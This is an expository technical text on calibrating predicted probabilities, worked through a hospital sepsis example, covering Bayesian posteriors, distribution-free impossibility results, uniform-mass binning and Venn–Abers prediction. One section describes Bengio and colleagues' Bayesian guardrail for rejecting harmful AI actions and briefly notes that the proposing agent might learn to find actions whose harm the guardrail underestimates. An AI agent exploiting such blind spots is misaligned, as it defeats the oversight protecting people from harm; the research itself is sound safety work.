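This holds at every sample size, including zero. But the average is over hospitals as well as patients, and it assumes that the two kinds of hospital occur in the proportions given by the prior. The initial report of 3% is correct on average across all such hospitals, even though it is wrong at each one. Dawid's 1982 paper gives a long-run version of the result, in which a consistent Bayesian must be certain of becoming well calibrated, but that certainty is relative to the Bayesian's own prior.

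For a single hospital, the prior can dominate until there is a lot of data. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the prior covers all possible rates but carries as much weight as a record of one case in 1,000 earlier patients. After one case in 100 new patients, the reported risk is 2/1,100, or 0.18%. After 100 cases in 10,000, it is 101/11,000, or 0.92%, so the data have largely corrected the prior.

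Data cannot correct a prior that gives the truth no weight. If the true rate is 10% and the prior allows only 1% and 5%, the reported risk approaches 5% as data accumulate. When every theory under consideration is wrong, the posterior converges to the best of them, much as a scaling method converges to the best curve in its family when none is correct.

### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use Bayesian posteriors to limit the risk from an AI system's actions. They propose a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of causing harm might exceed a threshold. The true probability of harm is unknown, so they look for a theory that is plausible given the data and predicts at least as much harm as the true theory.

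Their first result assumes i.i.d. data, a countable set of distinct theories, and a prior that gives the true theory τ* some positive weight. For a proposed action x, let τ̃ be the theory that maximises the posterior multiplied by the predicted probability of harm. Then, with probability 1, there is a sample size N beyond which

P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃).

The proof is that, with enough data, the true theory becomes and stays the most probable one, after which another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm.

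The result does not give a value for N, so the guarantee is asymptotic as well as model-based. Before N, the bound can be too low, as in the hospital example with sepsis as the harm. After one case in 100 patients, the products are 0.92 × 1% for the lower rate and 0.08 × 5% for the higher. The method therefore picks the lower rate and gives a bound of 1%, which is too low if the true rate is 5%.

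The second result drops the i.i.d. assumption and holds at every sample size. Each theory assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations, which may depend on one another. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior never increases on average. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight.

The guardrail can therefore ignore theories whose posterior has become too small. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in this set. The highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm, for every action at every time.

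In the hospital example, P(τ*) is one half, so δ = 0.1 requires α below 0.05. The 5% theory still has about 8% of the posterior, so it stays in the set and the bound is 5%. This bound is correct whichever of the two rates is true.

Choosing α, however, requires a lower bound on the prior weight of the true theory, and that bound cannot be determined from the data. If the weight is zero, no positive α is small enough. If it is very small, the guardrail becomes extremely cautious. For example, with a million equally weighted theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below one in 20 million, so even theories that the data have almost ruled out affect the guardrail.

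Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion. The game had 1,024 possible settings, all equally probable under the prior, so the true setting always had positive weight. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the Bayesian's average prediction.

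The guarantee covers only very small values of α in this game. A δ of 0.1 requires an α below about 0.0001, and there is no guarantee for α above 1/1,024. For larger values, the estimate still exceeded the true probability of harm more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large α usually made the estimate too low.

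Outside a small game, nobody could compute the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate it, and they list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem. The agent that proposes actions might also learn to find ones whose harm the network underestimates.

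## What no distribution-free method can deliver

Scaling methods and Bayesian posteriors can fail when their assumptions are false. A hospital might therefore assume only that its patients are i.i.d., and ask for an interval around each patient's own probability of sepsis, P(Y = 1 | X). If Cₙ is the interval computed from n past patients, the requirement is

for every P: Pr(P(Y = 1 | X) ∈ Cₙ(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

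The requirement allows a 90% interval to miss the true probability for 10% of patients. Even so, Barber proves that, if no two patients ever have the same record, any interval that meets the requirement must also contain the label with probability at least 1 − α. The label is 0 or 1, so an interval for a patient with a 50% risk usually has to stretch from 0.5 to either 0 or 1.

### Two hospitals with the same data

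Suppose that in Hospital A every patient has a 50% probability of sepsis. In Hospital B each possible record always leads to sepsis or never does, so every patient's probability is 0 or 1. The pattern of outcomes across records is as irregular as if somebody had tossed a coin for each one.

If no record recurs, the outcomes in both hospitals look like coin tosses, so a statistician cannot tell the hospitals apart. Any method must therefore produce the same intervals in both. In Hospital B, each patient's true probability equals the label, which is 0 or 1, so a valid 90% interval contains the label 90% of the time. The interval must also contain the label 90% of the time in Hospital A, even though every patient's true probability there is 0.5.

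If records repeated, we could tell the hospitals apart, because two patients with the same record would have different outcomes half the time in Hospital A and never in Hospital B. Barber's theorem therefore applies to nonatomic distributions, in which no single record has a positive probability.

The proof replaces the coin-toss pattern with a long list of M imaginary patients, each with a record and an outcome, drawn from any nonatomic distribution P. This list then serves as the whole population, from which patients are drawn at random with replacement. Each record on the list has only one outcome, so a patient's own probability again equals the label. The interval is valid for every distribution, including the one defined by this list, so it contains the label with probability at least 1 − α.

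Drawing with replacement differs from drawing without replacement only if the same patient comes up twice, which happens with probability at most n²/M. Drawing without replacement from a fresh list is the same as drawing from P itself. Under P, the interval therefore contains the label with probability at least 1 − α − n²/M. For 1,000 patients and a list of a billion, the last term is 0.001. Because the list is imaginary, M can be arbitrarily large, so the term drops out of the bound.

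Barber credits this construction to Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, whose book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005) shows that such intervals must often include 0 or 1. She adds an exact lower bound on their average length.

### How long the intervals must be

Hospital B is only one of many populations that could produce the same data as Hospital A. Data from patients who all have true probability t would look the same as data from patients whose probabilities vary irregularly from record to record with an average of t. Barber shows that the interval must therefore contain, with probability at least 1 − α, any random number Z between 0 and 1 that has mean t and is independent of the interval. Each choice of Z gives a lower bound on the interval's length.

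For t = 0.5, let Z be uniform between 0 and 1. An interval contains a uniform random point with probability equal to its length, so 90% coverage requires an average length of at least 0.9.

For t = 0.01, let Z be zero with probability 80% and otherwise uniform between 0 and 0.1. Its mean is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, as required. An interval that always contains zero covers Z at least 80% of the time. To reach 90%, it must also cover Z half the time when Z is drawn from the uniform distribution, so its average length must be at least 0.05.

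| True probability for every patient | Minimum average length, 90% coverage | Minimum average length, 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The table omits sample size because it makes no difference. For an event that affects 1% of patients, a 90% textbook interval for the hospital's average risk is about 0.3 percentage points wide with 10,000 patients and about 0.03 with a million. The interval for a patient's own risk is at least five percentage points wide on average in both cases.

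Barber also constructs a method whose average length approaches the minimum whenever the true probabilities can be estimated consistently. When the average risk is 1%, the method resembles a simple argument. At most 10% of patients can have a risk of 10% or more, so an interval from 0 to 10% contains the true risk for at least 90% of them. Choosing the upper limit at random between 0 and 10% keeps the guarantee and halves the average length. Both intervals use only the patients' average risk. When every patient's risk is 50%, the best method is even less useful, because it gives the whole range from 0 to 1 for 90% of patients and an empty interval for the rest.

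The bound depends on how close the true probabilities are to 0 or 1. If they all lie between 20% and 80%, the intervals have an average length of at least 0.75 at 90% coverage. They can be short only if most patients' outcomes are nearly certain.

Distribution-free intervals can also be short if records recur often enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues give one for K possible records and n patients whose average length is at most 2√(ln(2/α)) × √(K/n) at coverage 1 − α. With 100 possible records and a million patients, that is at most 3.5 percentage points at 90% coverage. But a record with 30 yes-no entries can take more than a billion forms, and the bound then exceeds 1, so it is useless. Lee and Barber extended the lower bound in 2021 to features that can repeat but take very many values. It therefore still matters for real data sets, which are never strictly nonatomic because computers store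 only finitely many different records.

### Averages, medians and the error of an estimate

The same difficulty affects numerical outcomes, such as blood pressure. Without assumptions about the distribution, locating the median blood pressure among patients with the same record is about as hard as predicting an individual patient's blood pressure. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (Medarametla and Candès, 2021) shows that any distribution-free interval for the median must also cover the individual patient's blood pressure, again if records never recur. Conversely, any distribution-free 95% prediction interval for the individual's blood pressure is a 90% interval for the median.

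If an outcome has no upper limit, no distribution-free method can usefully bound even its overall average. Suppose one patient in a million has a hospital bill of $10 billion. Such patients add $10,000 to the average bill, but a sample of 1,000 bills misses all of them 99.9% of the time. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that a distribution-free interval for the mean of an unbounded quantity has infinite expected length. This problem doesn't arise for yes-no events, so a hospital can put a Clopper–Pearson interval around its overall sepsis rate.

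None of this contradicts Stone's theorem that nearest-neighbour estimates approach each patient's own probability. In Hospital A the estimates approach 0.5, but the hospital cannot show that they are close to it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of this for any estimate of the probabilities. Suppose a method also reports an upper limit on the estimate's average error that holds with high probability for every distribution. If records never recur, that limit must usually be at least the average of p(1 − p), where p is a patient's own probability. This average is 0.25 in Hospital A. For a 1% event it is 0.0099, so the hospital could not certify an average error much smaller than the risk.

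### Why scaling methods cannot be calibrated for every distribution

Gupta and colleagues apply Barber's argument to the less ambitious target, P(Y = 1 | f(X)), the frequency of sepsis among patients with the same score. The first of their three linked theorems is that approximate calibration and confidence intervals for these frequencies are nearly equivalent.

The second is Barber's theorem with the score in place of the patient's record. If no score recurs, a distribution-free interval for the frequency must also contain the label. Suppose the true frequency is 50% at every score. A 90% interval then contains 0.5 and the label each at least 90% of the time, so it contains both at least 80% of the time. Since the label is 0 or 1, an interval containing both is at least 0.5 long, so the average length is at least 0.4.

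The third theorem concerns Platt scaling, temperature scaling and every other recalibration method that uses a strictly increasing curve. Such a curve never gives two different scores the same corrected value, so patients who share a corrected score are exactly those who shared an original one, and correction does not change the frequency to be estimated. If the corrected score were within ε of that frequency with 90% probability for every distribution, then the corrected score plus or minus ε would be a distribution-free interval of length 2ε. But any such interval must have an average length of at least 0.4 for some distribution, so ε is at least 0.2 at every sample size.

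The coin-toss pattern, in which each score has its own fixed outcome, gives an even worse result. The true frequency at a new score is 0 or 1, and past patients provide no clue to which. If ε is below 0.5, no number is within ε of both 0 and 1, so the corrected score is within ε of the true frequency for only about half of new patients. A scaling method therefore cannot guarantee an error below 50 percentage points with 90% probability. It could guarantee an error of about 50 points by moving every score close to 50%.

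Gupta and colleagues conclude that distribution-free calibration is possible only if the model's outputs take at most countably many values, meaning values that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At least one of these values must then have a positive probability, because otherwise the probabilities would add up to zero. Some scores therefore recur, and the hospital can count the outcomes of the cases that receive them. If the outputs can be any number in some interval, there is a distribution under which no score ever recurs. Binning methods report only finitely many values, so the impossibility does not apply to them.

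A distribution-free guarantee requires a model to have countably many possible scores, but that is not enough. A standard 32-bit number can take about a billion values between 0 and 1, and a hospital with 10,000 patients might rarely see the same score twice. The coin-toss argument applies whenever the possible scores greatly outnumber the patients, so in practice the guarantee depends on how many patients share each score.

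Gupta and colleagues prove the theorem only for strictly increasing curves, and conjecture that it holds for every parametric method with continuous outputs. Their definition of calibration in the limit also requires the same sequence of errors εₙ to shrink to zero for all models and distributions. The theorem therefore does not rule out a strictly increasing curve that becomes calibrated at a different speed for each distribution. Temperature scaling fails even this weaker requirement, as the example with two logits showed.

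### Prediction sets for each patient

Prediction sets avoid Barber's result because the hospital eventually observes the labels that the sets are supposed to contain. Distribution-free methods can guarantee that 90% of the sets are right on average over patients. A doctor would probably prefer a guarantee for the patient in front of them, which would require that

for every P and almost every record x: Pr(Y ∈ S(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

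Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can give a distribution-free guarantee of coverage at every value of the inputs. As Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, prediction intervals for a numerical outcome would need infinite expected length under every non-discrete distribution to provide this guarantee.

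The reason is that some tiny group of patients with records close to this one might have very different outcomes. If the group is small enough, the hospital's sample almost certainly includes none of its members, yet the guarantee has to hold for them too. Their blood pressure could be anything, so the set must include each possible value with probability at least 90%. For a yes-no event, this applies to both labels, so the set is {0, 1} at least 80% of the time. This is true even if the record perfectly predicts the outcome, when sets with only an average guarantee could name a single label for almost everyone.

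A weaker requirement is 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 5% of patients. The hospital can meet it with sets that have 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fall in one group of 5%, they affect only 10% of that group. But these sets can be much larger than sets with 90% coverage, and Barber, Candès and colleagues prove lower bounds on length for this kind of guarantee as well.

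Later work has looked for other compromises but has not overcome this limit. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) still accepts that strict coverage for each patient forces trivial prediction sets when features are continuous.

### How much the impossibility results matter

These proofs use distributions that no doctor would expect. In Hospital B, a difference of a thousandth of a degree in a patient's temperature could change the probability of sepsis from 0 to 1. But the lower bounds hold for every nonatomic distribution, however smooth, so a hospital that wants a guarantee that would also hold in Hospital B gets wide intervals even if its own patients are like those of Hospital A.

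Short intervals become possible again under a smoothness assumption. For a single feature, Angelopoulos and colleagues put the achievable width at roughly n^(−q/(2q + 1)), where q is again the degree of smoothness. This is the square root of Stone's rate for the squared error. If one ignores constants and logarithms, a million patients give a width of about 0.01 for q = 1 (a bounded slope) and 0.004 for q = 2 (a bounded second derivative).

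But the hospital must choose q in advance. If it wants valid intervals for every q down to 0.1, the width with a million patients is about 0.32, even if the true curve is much smoother. As the smallest permitted q approaches zero, the intervals stop shrinking as patients are added. The hospital cannot tell from its data which q is right, because Hospital A's perfectly smooth curve and Hospital B's extremely rough one produce the same data. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore describe such assumptions as "untestable".

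Liu, Cai and Li (2023) are more optimistic in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*. They argue that earlier impossibility results use definitions of success for individuals that are impractical or too conservative. They estimate quantiles for each patient, such as the blood pressure that 90% of patients with the same record stay below, and bound the average squared error instead of requiring a valid interval.

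Despite the title, their guarantee is model-based in the sense used here, because it assumes that the quantile changes by at most L per unit of distance between records, along with some technical conditions. With d features, the squared error then falls roughly in proportion to (Lᵈ/n)^(2/(d + 2)). With ten features, doubling L means the hospital needs 1,024 times as many patients for the same error.

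Reducing L also improves the estimates. Liu and colleagues first predict the outcome with an ordinary model and then estimate the quantiles of its errors. If the errors vary less from patient to patient than the outcomes do, L is smaller, and halving it helps as much as having 1,024 times the data. But the hospital still does not know L, and Liu and colleagues show that without a smoothness assumption the estimates can improve arbitrarily slowly. Smoothness is plausible for temperature or blood pressure, but it is harder to judge for a record with hundreds of entries, where it is not obvious what makes two patients close.

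A hospital that prefers not to assume smoothness can choose an easier target, a "blurred" probability averaged over patients whose records are similar to this patient's. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe distribution-free intervals for this average. The intervals can be short, but the patient's own risk may differ from the average.

Changing the measure of error helps too. ECE, the average miscalibration, can change a lot when scores barely change. Suppose half of all patients will have the event, and a model gives 49.9% to those who will and 50.1% to those who won't. The true frequencies at these scores are 100% and 0%, so the ECE is 0.501. If the model gave everyone 50% instead, each score would change by only 0.1 percentage points, but the ECE would fall to zero.

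Błasiok and colleagues proposed a measure in 2023 that does not jump in this way. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change that would turn the scores into perfectly calibrated ones:

the minimum of the average of |g(X) − f(X)|, over all perfectly calibrated g.

In the example, the distance is at most 0.001. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the distance has distribution-free confidence bounds even when scores vary continuously. A simple upper bound comes from rounding every score to the nearest whole percentage, which moves each score by at most 0.005. The rounded scores take only 101 values, so the hospital can estimate the frequency at each. The distance for the original scores is at most the ECE of the rounded scores plus 0.005.

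A hospital can therefore certify scores from Platt or temperature scaling as close to calibrated without assuming that the fitted curve is right. But being close to calibrated does not make the scores safe for every use. In the example, a doctor who treated everyone with a score above 50% would treat exactly the wrong half of the patients. Rounding the scores first would prevent this, because every patient would then have a score of 50%.

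## Methods that give distribution-free calibrated probabilities

A distribution-free guarantee is useful only if many patients share each reported probability. Rounding scores to whole percentages groups patients, but the groups can be very uneven. If the event is rare, thousands of patients may have scores that round to 1% and only two or three may have scores that round to 60%, so the hospital could estimate the event's frequency well for the 1% group but very poorly for the 60% group.

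Uniform-mass binning instead puts about the same number of patients from the calibration set in each group. Zadrozny and Elkan proposed it in 2001 under the name histogram binning. It became a standard method, but had no finite-sample guarantee until Gupta and Ramdas proved one in 2021.

### Uniform-mass binning

The hospital needs a trained model, n calibration patients and a chosen number of bins, B.

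1. It runs the model on the calibration patients and sorts them by score.
2. It picks B − 1 of these patients, evenly spaced in the sorted list, and uses their scores as the edges between bins.
3. In each bin, it computes the fraction of patients who had the event, leaving out the patients who mark the edges.
4. It finds the bin that contains a new patient's score and reports that bin's fraction.

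With 2,900 patients and ten bins, the scores of nine patients set the bin edges, and each bin holds 289 or 290 of the remaining patients. The model's scores only determine each patient's bin. If the patients in a bin have scores around 40% but 6% of them have the event, the hospital reports 6%.

Gupta and Ramdas prove that, for every distribution, there is a probability of at least 1 − α that all the reported fractions are within ε of the true frequencies, where

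ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) ).

Here ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down, and ⌊n/B⌋ − 1 is the fewest patients any bin can have left for counting. The guarantee is the stricter, conditional kind.

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. If m independent outcomes share the event probability p, and p̂ is the observed fraction, then

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

for every m and every p. Setting the right-hand side to α/B and solving for ε gives √(ln(2B/α)/(2m)), so each bin has a probability of at most α/B of missing by more than this. The union bound, which is the fact that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, then limits the probability of a miss in any of the B bins to α.

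For 2,900 patients, ten bins and α = 0.1, the logarithm is 5.30 and m is 289, so ε is √(5.30/578), or about 0.096. Zadrozny and Elkan's original algorithm also counts the patients whose scores set the bin edges. One extra patient can change a bin's fraction by at most 1/290, which raises ε to 0.099.

A marginal guarantee needs fewer patients because a new patient falls into only one bin. The union bound is therefore unnecessary, and ln(2B/α) becomes ln(2/α). About 1,500 patients are then enough for an error of 0.1 with 90% probability. The proof requires every bin to have a different predicted probability, which the hospital can ensure by adding a tiny random number to each probability.

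This marginal guarantee is stronger than the definition requires, because the 10% limit on failures applies to each bin separately, including the one with the highest-risk patients. But once the bin edges are set, errors in different bins are independent, so the probability that at least one of the ten estimates is off by more than 0.1 could be as high as 65%. A hospital that uses all ten estimates therefore has reason to want the conditional guarantee.

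Gupta and Ramdas also bound the average miscalibration, or ECE. Its mean over possible calibration sets is at most about √(B/(2n)), which is 4.2 percentage points for ten bins (B) and 2,900 patients (n).

### Why the same patients can set the edges and the frequencies

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent outcomes. The bin edges depend on the calibration patients, so it isn't obvious that the outcomes inside a bin are still independent. Earlier proofs avoided the problem by using some patients to set the edges and the others to estimate the frequencies.

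Suppose there are 101 patients and two bins. The 51st patient in the sorted list scores 3% and marks the edge between the bins. The other 50 patients in the lower bin have scores that the hospital knows, from the edge, only to be under 3%. Gupta and Ramdas show that, given the edge, these 50 patients in no particular order have the same distribution as 50 new independent draws from all patients who score below 3%. The same is true between any two neighbouring edges. The modified algorithm leaves out the patient who marks the edge because the edge is that patient's exact score.

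If patients can have identical scores, the hospital also needs a consistent rule for breaking ties, such as adding a tiny random number to each score.

The argument works because the bin edges depend on scores and not on outcomes. If a hospital moved an edge until a bin contained a long run of patients without the event, the bin's observed fraction of events would tend to be too low, and Hoeffding's inequality would no longer apply.

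Calibration needs far fewer patients when the data are not split. For ten bins and (0.1, 0.1) marginal calibration, the earlier theory requires about 17,500 patients, roughly 8,000 to set the bin edges and 9,500 to estimate the frequencies. This figure is too low for the theory as published, because Gupta and Ramdas assumed that a constant in the proof could be reduced to 100, whereas the published proof needs at least 2,000. With that value, setting the edges alone would take about 166,000 patients.

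### A test on credit defaults

Gupta and Ramdas compared the two versions by predicting the probability of default for credit-card customers, using 30,000 customer records. They fitted a logistic regression on 10,000 customers and corrected its scores by Platt scaling on another 5,000. From the remaining 15,000, they drew a calibration set of up to 10,000 customers and a test set of 5,000, and repeated the draw 100 times. They used ten bins throughout. For each ε, they measured the share of test customers whose reported probability was within ε of the default frequency in their bin.

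| | Separate cases for edges and frequencies | Same cases for both |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that theory requires for (0.1, 0.1) marginal calibration | 17,500 | about 1,500 |
| Cases that were enough in the credit data | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of customers within 0.05, with 1,000 cases | 63% | 79% |

The old guarantee was therefore too cautious by a factor of about 17, and the new one by a factor of three. With larger calibration sets of 3,000 and 7,000 cases, the measured errors were close to what the formula allows. At 7,000 they looked slightly larger than allowed, which Gupta and Ramdas attribute to the size of the test set. With only about 500 test customers per bin, chance alone makes the errors look larger than they are.

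A method can do well on the marginal measure even if one bin is inaccurate. In an illustration with ten bins, nine had errors below 4 percentage points and the tenth had an error of 7.1. In the credit data, isotonic regression and equal-width bins did well on this measure but poorly when every bin had to be accurate, because some of their bins contained few customers.

The hybrid method of Kumar and colleagues reports a fitted curve's average in each bin. It was nearly the best method with 1,000 calibration cases but did worse than uniform-mass binning with 7,000. With 1,000 cases, each bin has only 100 outcomes, so a reasonable curve fitted on thousands of other customers is more informative than the outcome frequency in the bin.

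The experiment used a single data set and drew the calibration and test cases at random from one pool of customers, which makes them exchangeable by design. It therefore shows that the formula is not wasteful when the cases are exchangeable, but it does not test that assumption.

### The trade against sharpness

More bins let the hospital distinguish more levels of risk, but leave fewer patients in each bin. The table gives ε in percentage points for the conditional guarantee with α = 0.1.

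| Number of bins | 1,000 patients | 20,000 patients | 1,000,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 42.6 | 9.3 | 1.3 |

With one bin, every patient gets the base rate, and 150 patients are enough for an error bound ε of 0.1. The guarantee is almost uninformative with 50 bins and 1,000 patients. Gupta and Ramdas suggest five bins for 1,000 cases, ten for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, though they call the choice subjective. Lowering α, the probability of failure, increases ε much less than adding bins does. For 2,900 patients and ten bins, reducing α from 10% to 1% raises ε only from 0.096 to 0.115.

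Bins of equal size also limit how high a reported probability can be. With ten bins, each contains 10% of patients, so if 2% of all patients develop sepsis, at most about 20% of those in the top bin can have it, even if the model ranks every sepsis case above every other patient. A few patients with a 70% risk would get the same lower probability as everyone else in the bin. Using 50 bins would remove this limit, since a bin with 2% of patients could consist entirely of sepsis cases, but the hospital would need far more data for the same ε.

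### Small risks

Because ε is an absolute error, ε = 0.1 is useless for a patient with a reported risk of 1%. Guaranteeing an error of at most half a percentage point in all ten bins using Hoeffding's inequality requires about 106,000 patients per bin, or more than a million in total.

Part of the problem is that Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a frequency of 50%. An outcome's variance, p(1 − p), is about 25 times as large at 50% as at 1%, so observed fractions vary much less for rare events. Gupta and colleagues use an empirical Bernstein bound, which takes the variance from the data. For bin b, with N_b patients, observed fraction π̂_b and observed variance V̂_b = π̂_b(1 − π̂_b), the true frequency π_b satisfies

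|π_b − π̂_b| ≤ √( 2V̂_b ln(3B/α) / N_b ) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N_b

in all B bins at once with probability at least 1 − α. When the variance is close to zero, the second term dominates, and the interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N_b instead of 1/√N_b.

A hospital could also use Clopper–Pearson intervals. Once the bin edges are set, the outcomes in a bin are independent and share one rate, so a 99% interval for each of ten bins gives at least 90% confidence that all ten intervals contain their bins' true rates. The next table compares the three kinds of interval at that level.

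| Events in the bin | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 289 | 0% to 10.6% | 0% to 9.0% | 0.1% to 3.7% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 0% to 2.6% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 0.8% to 1.3% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 48.4% to 51.6% | 48.1% to 51.9% | 48.7% to 51.3% |

The Bernstein bound helps much only when bins are large. With 289 patients, its second term alone is almost six percentage points. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is the shortest in each row, but with three events it still includes rates more than three times the observed rate. In the credit data, with 1,000 calibration cases, Gupta and Ramdas found that Clopper–Pearson intervals gave nearly the same results as Hoeffding's inequality, so their advantage over Hoeffding's depends on bins having frequencies close to 0 or 1.

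These intervals assume that the hospital fixes the number of patients in advance. If it keeps adding patients until an interval looks short enough, that interval is more likely to be misleading. Gupta and colleagues also give a bound that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, for bins fixed beforehand. They describe the increase in width as small, which is true of the rate at which the intervals shrink, but the constants are larger. With ten bins and α = 0.1, a bin with 500 events among 1,000 patients has a margin of about 19 percentage points under this bound, compared with 7 under the ordinary Bernstein bound.

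### Venn–Abers prediction

Isotonic regression also sorts patients into groups and reports the observed frequency in each, but nobody has to choose the number of groups. It uses patients' outcomes to determine which neighbours to pool, so the proof for uniform-mass binning does not apply. Vovk and Petej (2014), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, obtain a different guarantee by including the new patient in the fit. Because that patient's outcome is unknown, they fit isotonic regression twice, once for each possible outcome, and report both probabilities.

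The version in Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, keeps the trained model fixed and uses a separate calibration set. Suppose this set has four cases, with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, and a new case has a score of 0.5.

| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 (new) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels if the new case is 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
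| Isotonic fit | 0 | 1/3 | **1/3** | 1/3 | 1 |
| Labels if the new case is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Isotonic fit | 0 | 2/3 | **2/3** | 2/3 | 1 |

In both fits, the case scored 0.4 has label 1 and the case scored 0.6 has label 0, so a curve that cannot fall must give the three middle cases the same value, which is the average of their labels. That average is 1/3 if the new label is 0 and 2/3 if it is 1. The method therefore reports p₀ = 1/3 and p₁ = 2/3, or the interval between them.

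With more data, one extra label changes the fit less, and the interval is usually much shorter. The hospital can also compute intervals quickly by preparing both fits for every possible score in advance and looking up each new patient's interval.

Venn–Abers prediction is one kind of Venn prediction, which allows any rule for grouping cases as long as the rule ignores their order of arrival and treats the new case like the others. The simplest rule puts all cases in one group. If k of n past patients had the event, the two predicted probabilities under this rule are k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1).

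### What the theorem guarantees

Let p_Y be the endpoint that matches the true label, so that it equals p₀ if the new patient does not have the event and p₁ if they do. Vovk and Petej prove that p_Y is perfectly calibrated:

P(Y = 1 | p_Y) = p_Y.

This property holds for every distribution and sample size, with no ε or α. Under mild conditions, any method that has this property and ignores the order of the calibration cases must contain a Venn predictor.

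The example illustrates the proof. Suppose the new case's true label is 0, so that the five labels in order of score are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. Because the cases are exchangeable, someone who saw all five without knowing which was new would consider each equally likely to be the new one. If the new case is among the middle three, p_Y is 1/3, and one of those three has label 1. For this observer, the probability that the new case has label 1, given that p_Y is 1/3, is therefore also 1/3. The same reasoning applies to every other group and every other set of five cases.

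But the hospital cannot use p_Y as a forecast, because which endpoint it equals depends on whether the patient develops sepsis. A method that always reported the interval from 0 to 1 would also satisfy the theorem, since p_Y would then equal the label. The theorem is therefore useful in practice only if the endpoints are close together, and even then the guarantee is weaker than it seems.

The interval need not contain the patient's own probability, although readers commonly assume it does. In the earlier example, half the patients have a 0.5% probability of sepsis and the other half 3.5%. If all patients are in one group and 20 of 1,000 past patients developed sepsis, the interval runs from 20/1,001 to 21/1,001, or from 2.0% to 2.1%, and no patient has a probability in that range.

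The interval often does not contain the group's true frequency either. Gupta and colleagues consider this one-group case in an appendix. The interval's width is 1/(n + 1), but chance moves the observed frequency by an amount of order 1/√n, which is far larger. With a true rate of 2% and 1,000 patients, the interval contains 2% only if exactly 20 of them have the event, which happens about 9% of the time. With 100,000 patients, the interval contains 2% less than 1% of the time. A doctor who mistook it for a confidence interval would be wrong more often as the hospital collected more data.

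Gupta and colleagues object that the theorem does not make clear which number to report or what guarantee that number would have. They tried to prove that the midpoint is approximately calibrated, with an error of half the interval's width, but the one-group case convinced them that no such general result is possible. They conjecture that some value in the interval is approximately calibrated if the permitted error also includes a term of order 1/√n. Their own bounds for histogram binning, which is a kind of Venn prediction, are a result of this type.

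The interval is still useful despite this objection, because its width measures how much a single additional case could change the prediction. A wide interval is a sign that few past patients resemble this one, and Vovk and Petej advise against discarding this information. They also derive a weaker guarantee that does not depend on choosing an endpoint. The event's overall rate lies between the average lower endpoint and the average upper endpoint, where the averages are over patients and calibration sets. But this only checks the base rate, so a forecaster who gives every patient the past frequency also passes.

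### Merging the two numbers

Users often want a single probability. Vovk and Petej choose the p for which the extra log-loss, compared with reporting the correct endpoint, is the same whichever outcome occurs. This gives

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁),

which is 0.5 in the example with four calibration cases. For a rare event, the merged value is close to the upper endpoint. If p₀ is 1% and p₁ is 3%, it is 2.9%, because log-loss penalizes an underestimated risk heavily if the event then occurs.

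The merged value is never exactly 0% or 100%, which removes the worst defect of isotonic regression. If k calibration cases did not have the event, the merged value is at least 1/(k + 2). In the example, ordinary isotonic regression would give 0% for a new case with a score of 0.1. The Venn–Abers interval for that case runs from 0 to 1/2, and the merged value is 1/3.

But the theorem does not cover the merged values, as Vovk and colleagues acknowledge, and their case for using them is empirical. With 4,000 training cases and 1,000 calibration cases from a standard benchmark, the merged values had a lower log-loss than Platt scaling for all six classifiers they tried. Isotonic regression had an infinite log-loss for all six. These results agree with the large comparison by Manokhin and Grønhaug. A hospital that wants a guarantee for the merged values can treat them as scores and apply uniform-mass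 binning with another set of calibration patients.

In the original version, the hospital retrains the whole model twice for each new patient, which is impractical for a large model. Vovk and Petej therefore also tested a simplified version that trains the model once and reuses the training cases for calibration. It was about as accurate, but it can violate even the guarantee about the overall rate.

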